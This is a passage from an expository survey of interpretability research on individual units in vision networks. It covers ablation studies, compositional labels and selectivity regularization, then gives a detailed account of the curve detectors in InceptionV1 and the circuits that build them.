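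In the extended study, Zhou and colleagues used units to explain individual decisions. They trained a simple classifier on the units' activations, multiplied each activation by the classifier's weight for the winning category, and listed the units with the largest products. For a picture classified as "gardening", these included units for people, arms and potted plants. When the classifier mistook a picture of gardening for "cutting vegetables", one of the leading units had responded to the ground as if it were a table. These explanations trace a decision back to named units, but a new classifier that the researchers had attached to the network made the decision. Finding out what the original network loses without a unit requires removing that unit, which several groups did from 2018 onwards.

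## Removing units and combining them, 2018 to 2020

From 2018, researchers switched units off to test whether networks use them, and looked for concepts in combinations of units to see whether other units carry the same information. The first large ablation study found that the most selective units were no more important to the network's performance than the others. Within months, a reply showed that removing one unit could greatly reduce accuracy, but only on a few classes.

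### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked why some networks classify new images well while others memorize their training images. They ablated units in three networks: a small one that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For convolutional units, they held the whole activation map at zero, having found that holding it at its average did more damage.

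Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as the researchers removed units. The researchers also trained 200 networks on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. If good networks depend little on any one unit, the selective units that other researchers had highlighted might not be important.

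To test this, Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that averages 3 on beagles and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

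A high index doesn't guarantee that the class that activates a unit most is present when the unit fires. With 1,000 equally common classes, a unit whose activation averages 10 on beagles and 1 on each other class scores 0.82, but beagles account for about 1 per cent of its total activation. The index also measures selectivity for the network's output classes, which may differ from the features it uses. In a network that classifies scenes, a perfect lamp detector would score low, because bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms all contain lamps. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features.

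They then compared each unit's index with how much removing it harmed the network's performance on test images, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.095 for the digit network, or almost no relationship, and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. The researchers concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying such units, or synthesizing images to excite them, could be misleading.

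### Losses on particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and ResNet-18 but recorded the accuracy for each class separately. One unit in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing any single unit in the layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points.

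A small example shows how both studies can be right. Suppose a network sorts scenes into 100 classes, with the same number of test images in each. Unit A responds to beds, and removing it lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 25 points and doesn't affect the other classes. Overall accuracy is the average over the classes, so it falls by 25 / 100 = 0.25 points. Unit B responds to something that occurs in every kind of scene, such as horizontal edges, and removing it lowers accuracy on every class by one point, so overall accuracy also falls by one point. B is therefore four times as important as A when measured by overall accuracy, but A, which is far more selective, is 25 times as important as B when measured by the largest drop in any one class.

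Gains on other classes can hide even more of the loss. If the network without unit A stops mistaking hotel rooms for bedrooms and gains ten points on hotel rooms, the overall loss shrinks to 0.15 points. Zhou and colleagues found that a few classes improved slightly when they removed a unit. They also confirmed the earlier result that removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but found that it did more damage to the class that suffered most.

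The class-by-class measure is better for judging whether a network uses a unit. Calling a unit a bed detector implies that it matters for recognising bedrooms, but not that it matters for beaches. However, picking the worst of 365 classes, each with 200 test images, will produce some large losses by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on random directions by rotating the layer's activations, setting one of the new axes to zero and rotating back. The resulting losses were less concentrated on particular classes than those from removing units, so chance does not explain the result for units. The researchers also used each unit's match with labelled concepts to predict which class would have the largest loss when the unit was removed. The predictions were right for 38.7 per cent of units in networks not used to fit the predictor, far above chance with 365 classes.

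Averaging explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, because with only ten classes, a 25-point loss on one would still lower overall accuracy by 2.5 points. Training methods affect how much a network depends on single units, and this may be part of the explanation. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks and found that it made units less selective and the network more robust to ablation. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalization and dropout both reduced the largest class losses. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which discourages a network from relying on any one of them.

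### Removing units in groups

Removing several units does much more damage. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by 28 points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did the same with a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a given class, using training images for the ranking and separate images for the test. They had labelled the four most important units for "ski resort" as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how accurately the network distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing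 scores 50 per cent, and how often it chose the right one of the 365 classes.

| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The first column averages the share of ski resorts the network recognizes and the share of other scenes it correctly rejects. If it rejects nearly all other scenes, as a network with 365 options normally would, it recognizes about 63 per cent of ski resorts when intact, 28 per cent without four units and 7 per cent without 20. The result for ski resorts was typical. Over all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent on the two-way test, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

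This is strong evidence that the network uses these units, but it does not support direct localization. Recognizing ski resorts depends on a group of units that also help recognize other scenes. If every class has 20 important units and the layer has 512 units, each unit is important to about 14 classes on average. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a concept tended to be important to many classes. This fits complex localization, as did the object units in the 2014 scene network.

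They also had better evidence than usual for the label of one unit, which responded to aeroplanes although no training label named them. Using a simple threshold on this unit's activation, they separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other classes with 85.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over aeroplanes and non-aeroplanes. The ImageNet photographs came from a different collection and were not limited to those that activated the unit most.

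### Removing objects from generated images

When researchers ablate units in a network that produces images, they can see what disappears, whereas in a classifier they see only a change in scores. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. A generator's units are active before the picture exists, so they can't detect anything in it, but researchers can still compare a unit's activation map with the objects that appear. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, well above the usual cut-off of 0.04. In all, 31 of the layer's 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a generator of living rooms, 65 units matched sofas.

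To find out which units produced an object, the researchers generated pictures with a set of units forced on and again with the same set forced to zero. They measured the set's causal effect as the difference in the object's area. Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so the researchers searched for sets that worked well together and kept the best 20 of 512 units for each object. They fixed the number at 20 to compare objects fairly, so it is not an estimate of how many units an object needs.

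In generated conference rooms, switching off a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which set was chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers suggested that objects are hard to remove when nearly every training picture of a scene contains them. In the 2020 study, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of churches reduced the area of trees by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them.

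The results support the use test, because the units affect the objects they match. They also count against exclusivity, because removing the 20 best tree units left nearly half the tree area. One window unit in a generator of kitchen images predicted large windows with 78.2 per cent accuracy, but the generator often drew windows when that unit was inactive.

Forcing the same 20 door units on, at the same values, produced doors of different sizes and styles on different buildings, and almost never produced one in the sky or on a tree. When Bau and colleagues traced the change through the later layers, they found that it had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. The effect of the door units therefore depends on the activity of other units, which a list that gives each unit one job would not show.

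### How many units a concept needs

Ablation can show that several units matter without showing how much each contributes to a concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured this in *Net2Vec* using Broden, the labelled collection behind Network Dissection. For each concept, they fitted a weight to every unit in a layer so that the weighted sum of activations marked the concept's pixels as well as possible. A second version predicted only whether the concept appeared in the image. They then compared the combinations with the best single unit on images not used for fitting.

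In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, combining units worked at least as well as using the best single unit for 75.7 per cent of concepts when marking a concept's pixels, and for 88.1 per cent when judging whether the concept was present. Performance at marking pixels peaked with combinations of about eight units for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. For judging presence, most kinds of concept needed about 50 units, while scenes needed about 15.

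A fitted combination should do at least as well as any single unit, because it can reproduce that unit by giving the others a weight of zero. Where it did worse, it often had too few examples to learn from. Of the 133 concepts for which it was worse at judging presence, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. Because some gain was expected, the size of the gain is more informative than its existence. Combinations raised the overlap scores by a factor of two to four for networks trained with labels, and five to six for networks trained without them. This shows that other units carry information about a concept that its best unit lacks, so exclusivity fails for most concepts. It doesn't show that later layers combine the units with the fitted weights.

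The best single unit also had zero overlap with the object in many images of dogs or trains, often because its activation never reached the threshold.

Fong and Vedaldi also counted the concepts for which each unit was the best single unit. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15 per cent of units were the best choice for at least 20 concepts when marking pixels, while many units in other layers were the best choice for none. Some sharing was inevitable, since the first layer has only 64 units for 682 concepts. A shared unit may also have only one function. One unit in a late layer matched sheep, horses and cows, and seems to have responded to the torso of a grazing animal, a single feature that has no name in the collection.

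### Labels made of several concepts

Researchers need labels longer than one word to tell a general feature from a mixture of unrelated ones. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, built such labels by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They started from the best single concepts for a unit, tried every way of adding one more concept, and kept the ten formulas with the highest IoU. They repeated the last two steps until the formulas reached ten concepts.

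For one unit in a scene-trained ResNet-18, the best single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit responds to sports grounds in general. Across the layer's 512 units, mean IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. A longer formula gives the search more ways to fit the data, so some rise was certain, but even the longest formulas left most of the mismatch unexplained.

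Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 88 of them (69 per cent) responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31 per cent) were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts. Some of the 88 had formulas that looked arbitrary but described a visible pattern. A unit for "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", for instance, responded to vertical rails. These counts depend on the researchers' judgement, because the line between an abstract feature and an unrelated mixture is not always clear. Superposition is one proposed explanation for polysemantic units.

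Longer labels also distinguished units that had seemed identical. Of the one-word labels in use, 42 per cent belonged to a single unit, compared with 97 per cent of the three-concept labels. This weakens the evidence that several units do exactly the same job, though longer labels are also less likely to match by chance.

The formulas helped to predict errors. A unit that contributed strongly to "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. When the researchers coloured the water blue, the network's prediction changed to "grotto", as did the predictions of several other networks. This suggests that the feature matters, but changing the picture affects many units at once. Mu and Andreas warned that their labels do not establish a causal chain from input to decision.

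The labels are also limited as descriptions. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) points out that the labels describe only a unit's highest activations, and extends the method to weaker ones. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that the original search may miss the best formula because it keeps only a few candidates at each step.

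### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units at all, because it removes a unit only after the network has trained with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) set out to avoid this weakness in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Redundant units can also mask the damage from ablation.

Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the measure of error that training reduces, called the loss. They used

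loss = classification loss − α × mean class selectivity

A negative α penalizes class selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training. The experiments used 20 trained copies of each network for every value of α.

Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 reduced the mean selectivity of a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as after ordinary training. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy at every setting tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

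The networks might have stayed selective despite the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, the researchers searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest class selectivity. Overall, these sums also became less selective as the penalty increased, but in the last two convolutional layers the highest selectivity they found hardly changed. In those layers, where object detectors are most common, combinations of units may have replaced selective single units.

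The experiment shows that a network can classify well with little class selectivity in its units. It does not show that a network with a bed unit does not use it, and it did not test selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita that found a different pattern for orientation, a simpler property. Removing units that were highly selective for orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

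### Ablation work in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have refined this picture. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of units in three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories. One was relevance, or how closely a unit's activation followed the margin by which the correct class outscored the others. The other was how easily the remaining units in the layer could replace it, which they estimated from the strength of the unit's signal and its overlap with the other units' signals. Signal strength and relevance were strongly correlated before training (about 0.7) but almost uncorrelated after training.

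When Safaai and colleagues removed units, measures of replaceability generally predicted the damage better than relevance did, although in VGG-16 the size of a unit's weights was the best single predictor. This supports the suspicion that redundancy hides the importance of some units. The results also bear on exclusivity, because in early layers a single similar unit could often compensate for a missing one, while deeper in the network a group of units more often did so together.

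Other studies examine vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that certain units in each layer contribute more to particular classes, much as Zhou and colleagues found in convolutional networks. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) finds that combinations of units correspond more closely to classes than single units do, and that removing a combination impairs recognition of its own class more than recognition of an unrelated one.

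*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) gives a clear recent example of the difference between what a unit responds to and how much the network uses it. The study examined a transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of a scene in radar images, where a grainy noise called speckle makes the reconstructions worse. Singh and Krishna found 36 units that responded selectively to speckle and reset them to the values they would have had on a clean image, but the reconstruction became slightly worse. Resetting 64 other units, about 2 per cent of one early layer, recovered 44.1 per cent of the lost quality. When they reset the 64 units while holding the speckle units at their noisy values, 96.5 per cent of that improvement remained.

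A researcher who tried to repair the network by choosing units according to what they respond to would have picked the wrong ones. The result doesn't show that the network ignores these units, because a speckle detector has no obvious reason to carry information about the scene underneath.

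## Curve detectors in InceptionV1, 2020 and 2021

Labelling and ablation studies usually covered hundreds of units, each only briefly. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI instead planned to spend a week on just ten units that respond to curved lines. The work took months, and they published the results in 2020. They then worked out how the network's weights produce these units and built a copy by hand, so their claims have more varied support than most claims about single units.

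The ten units are in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a network trained on ImageNet. The layer has 480 units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the project, describes the ten as responding to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves facing a particular way.

The team chose curves as a test case for a wider dispute. Almost everyone accepted that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, but many doubted that later layers contain detectors for heads or cars. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges and easy to draw. Curve detectors are also close enough to the input for researchers to trace their weights back to the pixels. Network Dissection was little help at this depth because it weakly matched many mixed3b units, including some that looked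 like curve detectors, to objects that such an early layer was unlikely to detect. One unit it matched to cats seemed to respond to left-pointing whiskers.

### Four claims about ten units

Cammarata and colleagues pointed out that people who disagree about whether a unit detects curves may have different claims in mind. They thought it fairly easy to show that when one of these units fires strongly, the image contains a curve. This is the selectivity test. They set out to defend four claims that were more open to dispute:

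- Causality: the units respond to curves themselves, and not to something that often accompanies curves in photographs.
- Generality: they respond to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii, and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together, they cover curves of every orientation.

The family claim departs from direct localization because it divides curve detection among ten units. None of the four claims is about the network's use of the curve detectors. *Zoom In* addresses that separately, reporting that next-layer units with large weights from the curve detectors respond to shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.

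### Images that make unit 379 fire

Much of the work concerned a single unit, 379. The researchers began with feature visualization and added a diversity term, which favors images that differ from one another. If the unit responded about equally to curves and cat faces, some of the images should have contained cat faces, but they all contained curves.

This is good evidence against a second function as strong as the first, but little evidence against a weaker one, because the procedure is designed to find the strongest responses. Later researchers also questioned how well such images explain a unit's behaviour.

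Many of the photographs that activated unit 379 most strongly showed clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. The researchers used attribution to find out which parts of the photographs were responsible. Before the network turns negative values into zero, the unit's activation is essentially a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, mixed3a. An activation of 3 with a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and an activation of 4 with a weight of −0.25 subtracts 1. The researchers calculated these contributions for each photograph and synthesized an image from the largest positive and negative ones. The resulting images showed that curves in the photographs were driving the unit.

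The unit's average activation before the cut-off at zero was about −200, and it fired in only 11 per cent of cases. Strong responses were exponentially rarer than weak ones. Photographs that produced the strongest responses contained curves like those in the synthesized images. Weaker responses came from curves that were too flat or turned slightly the wrong way. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation. A curve detector that responds partially to curves that nearly match its preferred one would be expected to show this gradual decline.

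To check this more carefully, Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they had activated the unit. The images were a random sample with the same number from each band of activation. He sorted them into curves of roughly the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves of the wrong orientation, and images with no curve. The labels matched the activations well, and strong activations were highly selective for curves. Hiding the activations removed one source of bias, but the labels still came from one person, who knew the hypothesis, and covered one unit.

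### Weighting activations by how often they occur

Because the researchers sampled each band equally, strong activations were far more common in the labelled set than in ordinary images. When they scaled the results back to real frequencies, strong firing was too rare to see on the plot. After this correction, the unit seemed to fire weakly or not at all on most of the images Cammarata had labelled as curves, so at face value it fails the coverage test.

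The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. The unit is silent in 89 per cent of cases, so if the labeller wrongly saw a curve in just one of every hundred of those, the mistakes would amount to 0.89 per cent of all cases. That could easily exceed the number of real curves that make the unit fire strongly. For this reason, the researchers did not publish a precision-recall curve, which would have shown how many curves the unit misses at each threshold. Their explanation is plausible, but how many of the curves in ordinary photographs the unit detects remains unmeasured.

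They proposed another way to judge which activations matter, the contribution to expected value. Multiplying each level of activation by its probability gives that level's share of the unit's average output. The table shows the calculation for an invented unit that also fires in 11 per cent of cases.

| Response | Share of cases (%) | Average activation | Contribution | Curves among these images (%) |
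|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 0 | 0 | not needed |
| Weak | 9 | 50 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Medium | 1.5 | 200 | 3.0 | 80 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 500 | 2.5 | 100 |

The contributions add up to 10, the unit's average activation. Strong responses occur in one case in 200 but supply a quarter of the output. Curves account for 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.5 per cent of all cases, about a third of those in which the unit fires, but supply 0.9 + 2.4 + 2.5 = 5.8 of the 10 units of output, or 58 per cent. This measure makes sense if the effect on the next layer is proportional to activation, which is roughly true because that layer multiplies each activation by a weight. Strong responses matter even more in layers that keep only the highest value in a neighbourhood.

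For unit 379, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55 per cent.

### The other 45 per cent

Nearly half of the unit's average output therefore came from images in which Cammarata had not seen a suitable curve, which is a lot for a unit that supposedly has no second function. The team suggested that these images were either labelling errors or noisy images that made the unit misfire. When they applied attribution to images labelled as having no curve, they found subtle curves in many of them. Cammarata had found faint curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages, and the team suggested that the unit was better than a person at detecting curves in these cases.

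Attribution is weaker evidence here than it was for the clocks. The inputs to unit 379 are mainly units that respond to lines and simpler curves, so an image synthesized from the active inputs will tend to contain lines and curves even if a patch of fur activated them. Unlike a clock's round rim, which anyone can check, a curve that becomes visible only after attribution has no independent check. A second person labelling the same images would have provided one.

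The evidence for purity is therefore strong for high activations and much weaker for low ones. Olah and colleagues allowed that the units might also fire for other stimuli that are rare or produce weaker activations. But weak activations make up most of the unit's firing. A second function that supplied a fifth of the unit's output through weak responses would fit within the 45 per cent, and feature visualization could easily miss it. Later layers might also use such responses, since Agrawal and colleagues had found in AlexNet that a classifier lost little accuracy when it was given only whether units were active and not how strongly.

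### Drawn curves and angles

Photographs are not labelled with the orientation and curvature of the curves in them, so the researchers drew curves, varied both properties in small steps, and recorded the response to each drawing. Physiologists had used the same method on cells in the visual cortex. Some simple drawings raised the activation of a curve unit to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The drawings leave out objects that contain curves in photographs, such as clock faces, so this is the most direct evidence that the curve itself causes the unit to activate.

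The drawings were also evidence that the units respond to curves in general. The units responded over a wide range of radii, and changing a curve's colour or filling in the shape made little difference. They responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tight. This follows from geometry. A straight line points in only one direction and a full circle contains arcs facing every way, so a tighter arc is more likely to include a stretch at the preferred orientation.

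Straight edges at the right orientation also produced a partial response. An edge can count as a curve with an infinite radius, but the result raised the possibility that the units respond to any shape with a suitably oriented side. The researchers tested this with angles. A plot of the responses showed two bands, each where one arm of the angle lined up with part of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, at the angle that most resembled the curve. The researchers then rounded off the corner in stages, and the peak response rose at each stage. So the units respond to roundness as well as orientation, at least when the alternative is an angle. The researchers acknowledged that they could not draw every possible shape.

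Barely perceptible changes to a drawing could shift a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations. The researchers called this behaviour fragile and had also seen it in much earlier layers. The detectors therefore generalize as a broad trend but can fail on individual images.

The units also responded more strongly when short lines crossed the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The team found this "combing" in several networks, including some trained on scenes, and had no settled explanation. The network might have learned it from wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or it might be a by-product of an easy way to build a curve detector. Another suggestion was that combing lets the network use curve units to help detect fur, which would give those units a second function.

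### Covering every orientation

To test whether the ten units form a family, the researchers took photographs that strongly excited one of them, rotated the photographs in steps, and recorded all ten units at each step. Each unit's tuning curve was bell-shaped and centered on its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response fell, the next unit's rose. This shows that the units respond to rotated versions of the same thing, which could not have been established by looking at each unit's top images separately.

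However, the ten units covered orientations unevenly. Their tuning curves for drawn curves had two large gaps at the top of the circle of orientations and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" detectors in the same layer, which respond to curves of two different orientations, help fill these gaps. But when a double curve unit fires, a later layer would need the output of other units to determine which of the two orientations is present. Gorton (2024) later found combinations of units that fill most of the gaps.

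Tuning curves can also mislead. In the next group of layers, unit 406 of mixed4a looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with unexplained responses at two other angles. A tuning curve for orientation could not have corrected that label. In photographs, however, the unit responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the authors thought it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They offered it as an example of how subjective such labels can be.

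In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, question whether the individual curve units are the right things to describe. They looked for "blocks" in InceptionV1's activations, which are small groups of directions in activation space that a fitted model switches on or off together. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation. Its activation indicates that a curve is present, and the position within the block indicates which way the curve faces. As a drawn curve turned through a full circle, the activity in the block traced a closed loop.

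Fel and colleagues gave this block 16 dimensions. To measure how it used them, they split the loop into periodic components, which repeat once, twice, three times or more as the curve makes a full turn. The first three components accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation. The component that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues used this to explain why some families of curve units respond at two opposite orientations. Cammarata and colleagues had seen such "echoes" in the two layers before mixed3b but not in mixed3b itself. Fel and colleagues concluded that single units give a fractured view of one continuous feature.

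A family of ordinary detectors would also produce a closed loop. Suppose four units respond best to curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. As a curve turns, their activations pass from (1, 0, 0, 0) through (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) and back to the start. The loop and the four detectors are two descriptions of the same activity, so finding the loop does not refute the claim that each unit responds to curves of one orientation. It does count against treating the ten units as ten independent features. The block describes orientation more compactly and without gaps. It also places curve detection in a group of units, which the family claim already partly did.

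### How the weights build a curve

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the weights back through the five layers to the pixels to show how the network builds these units. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to small edges at one orientation. The second combines them into units that respond to an edge whichever side of it is brighter. Units in the third layer respond to longer lines and very small curves. The fourth, mixed3a, contains better line detectors and early curve detectors, and the fifth, mixed3b, combines these into the ten curve units.

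The last step is the easiest to see in the weights. A curve unit in mixed3b has a five-by-five grid of weights for each unit in mixed3a, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues plotted the grid that connects an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The large positive weights formed a curve, surrounded by weights that were negative or close to zero. At each point along its preferred curve, the later unit becomes more active if an early detector responds to a short piece of curve with the right orientation. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative at the same points.

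A simplified unit for arches, with only three positive weights, shows why this works. An arch rises on the left, is level at the top and falls on the right. The unit has a weight of +2 on each of its detectors, which respond to rising lines at the lower left, level lines at the top and falling lines at the lower right. Its bias is −3. Each detector outputs 1 if its line is present and 0 otherwise. A complete arch gives 6 − 3 = 3. An arch with one side hidden gives 4 − 3 = 1, a weak response to an imperfect curve. A straight level line activates only the top detector, and 2 − 3 is negative, so the unit does not fire. A bowl falls on the left and rises on the right, and negative weights on those lines would push its total further below zero, much as curves of the wrong orientation did for unit 379.

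The other nine units have nearly the same weights, rotated. Rotating the positions of the arch unit's weights by 90 degrees and replacing each line detector with the one for a line turned by 90 degrees would produce a unit for arches lying on their side. The researchers call this pattern equivariance. The line and early curve detectors also come in rotated sets, so understanding one member of each family is largely enough to understand the rest. This reduces the amount to explain in the circuit by a factor of about 50.

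The weights also provide evidence about purity that does not depend on a choice of images. A second function would need its own inputs, and Olah and colleagues saw no sign of any in the large weights. They did not understand the role of many smaller weights, however. This gap is substantial because each curve unit has 6,400 weights, 25 for each of the 256 units in mixed3a. Several hundred small weights could together produce the kind of weak response that makes up the unexplained 45 per cent. The plotted weights are also a simplification. The network compresses the output of mixed3a into fewer channels and sets negative values to zero before applying the five-by-five filters. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the zeroing step between them.

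### A curve detector written by hand

In the most unusual test, Chris Olah and Cammarata rebuilt the circuit by hand. They set about 50,000 weights in a blank network, based on their account of how lines become curves, without copying the trained weights. They then showed the same drawn curves to this network and the trained one and compared the responses.

*Curve Circuits* says the hand-written units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, and *Zoom In* calls the match significant but not exact. The hand-written units lacked the natural units' tolerance of changes in colour and texture, so InceptionV1's curve units must also rely on mechanisms that the account of lines and curves leaves out. This fits the research notes for *Curve Circuits*, which credit Cammarata with tracing how the early layers gradually add texture and colour to their shape detectors.

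In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, the philosopher Rabiza (2024) uses the study as a model case of mechanistic explanation. Using the terms of Bechtel and his co-authors, he says the researchers decomposed curve detection into simpler operations, localized each one in a family of units, and recomposed the parts into a working model. He takes the model's match with InceptionV1 to indicate that the decomposition succeeded and accurately reflects how the circuit is organized.

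The match shows only that the operations the researchers listed are enough to produce curve detectors that respond to drawn curves much as the real ones do. Vague explanations often fail this test because nobody can build anything from them. But different sets of weights can produce similar responses, so the copy alone would not show that InceptionV1 works the same way. That claim depends on the plots of the trained weights, where the researchers first saw the algorithm.

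The comparison also cannot show whether unit 379 is a pure curve detector. If the unit had a second function involving fur, the copy would lack it, but both could still respond identically to drawn curves. Testing for purity would require comparing them on the photographs that made unit 379 fire despite containing no obvious curve.

Some evidence suggests that other networks also use this algorithm. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, though they described the evidence as anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a similar sequence in a vision transformer. Features for colour contrast combine into a line detector, line detectors into a curve detector, and both into a detector for the upper half of a curve. The researchers extracted these features from the network's activations and did not study single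 units, so the result supports the sequence of operations more than the idea that each operation has its own unit.

### Curve units share a branch

The curve units are also grouped together in the network. Most of InceptionV1's layers consist of four branches, which process the same input separately before the network joins their outputs. One branch uses five-by-five filters, and in mixed3b it contains 96 of the 480 units. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) counted 30 units in mixed3b that respond to curves or to shapes made of curves, such as circles, spirals and S-shapes, and found all 30 in this branch.

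If each of the 30 had an independent one-in-five chance of being there, the probability of finding them all there would be (1/5)^30, or about 1 in 10^21. That rules out a random scatter, but Voss and colleagues raised the objection that curve units might form wherever the filters are largest, because a filter that covers more of the image is better suited to large shapes. They replied that mixed3a contains fairly similar features at the same scale and also has a five-by-five branch, but its curve units are outside that branch. The branch specializes in colour, and its 32 units include all nine of the layer's detectors that distinguish colour from black and white. Filter size alone therefore cannot explain the pattern, though it may still contribute.

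They proposed that specialization arises from a feedback loop during training. If the early part of a branch develops features that are useful for curves, the later part can build curve detectors more easily, which in turn leads training to produce more such features in the early part. To test whether such groups form without branches, they analysed the weights between the first two layers of networks where those layers have no branches. The strongest pattern in those weights separated colour units from black-and-white ones. This suggests that branches reveal a grouping that the network would develop without them. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (Brokman and Gilboa, 2022) describes earlier observations of specialization as qualitative and analyses how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, produces it.

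The branch of the layer where the curve units cluster also contains 66 other units, including a disproportionate number of detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur. Many of these detectors use the same simpler features as the curve units. All 96 units in the branch receive the same compressed version of the previous layer's output, so training that altered those shared channels to improve an eye detector could also change the curve detectors.

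## High-low frequency detectors, 2021, and similar cells in mouse cortex, 2026

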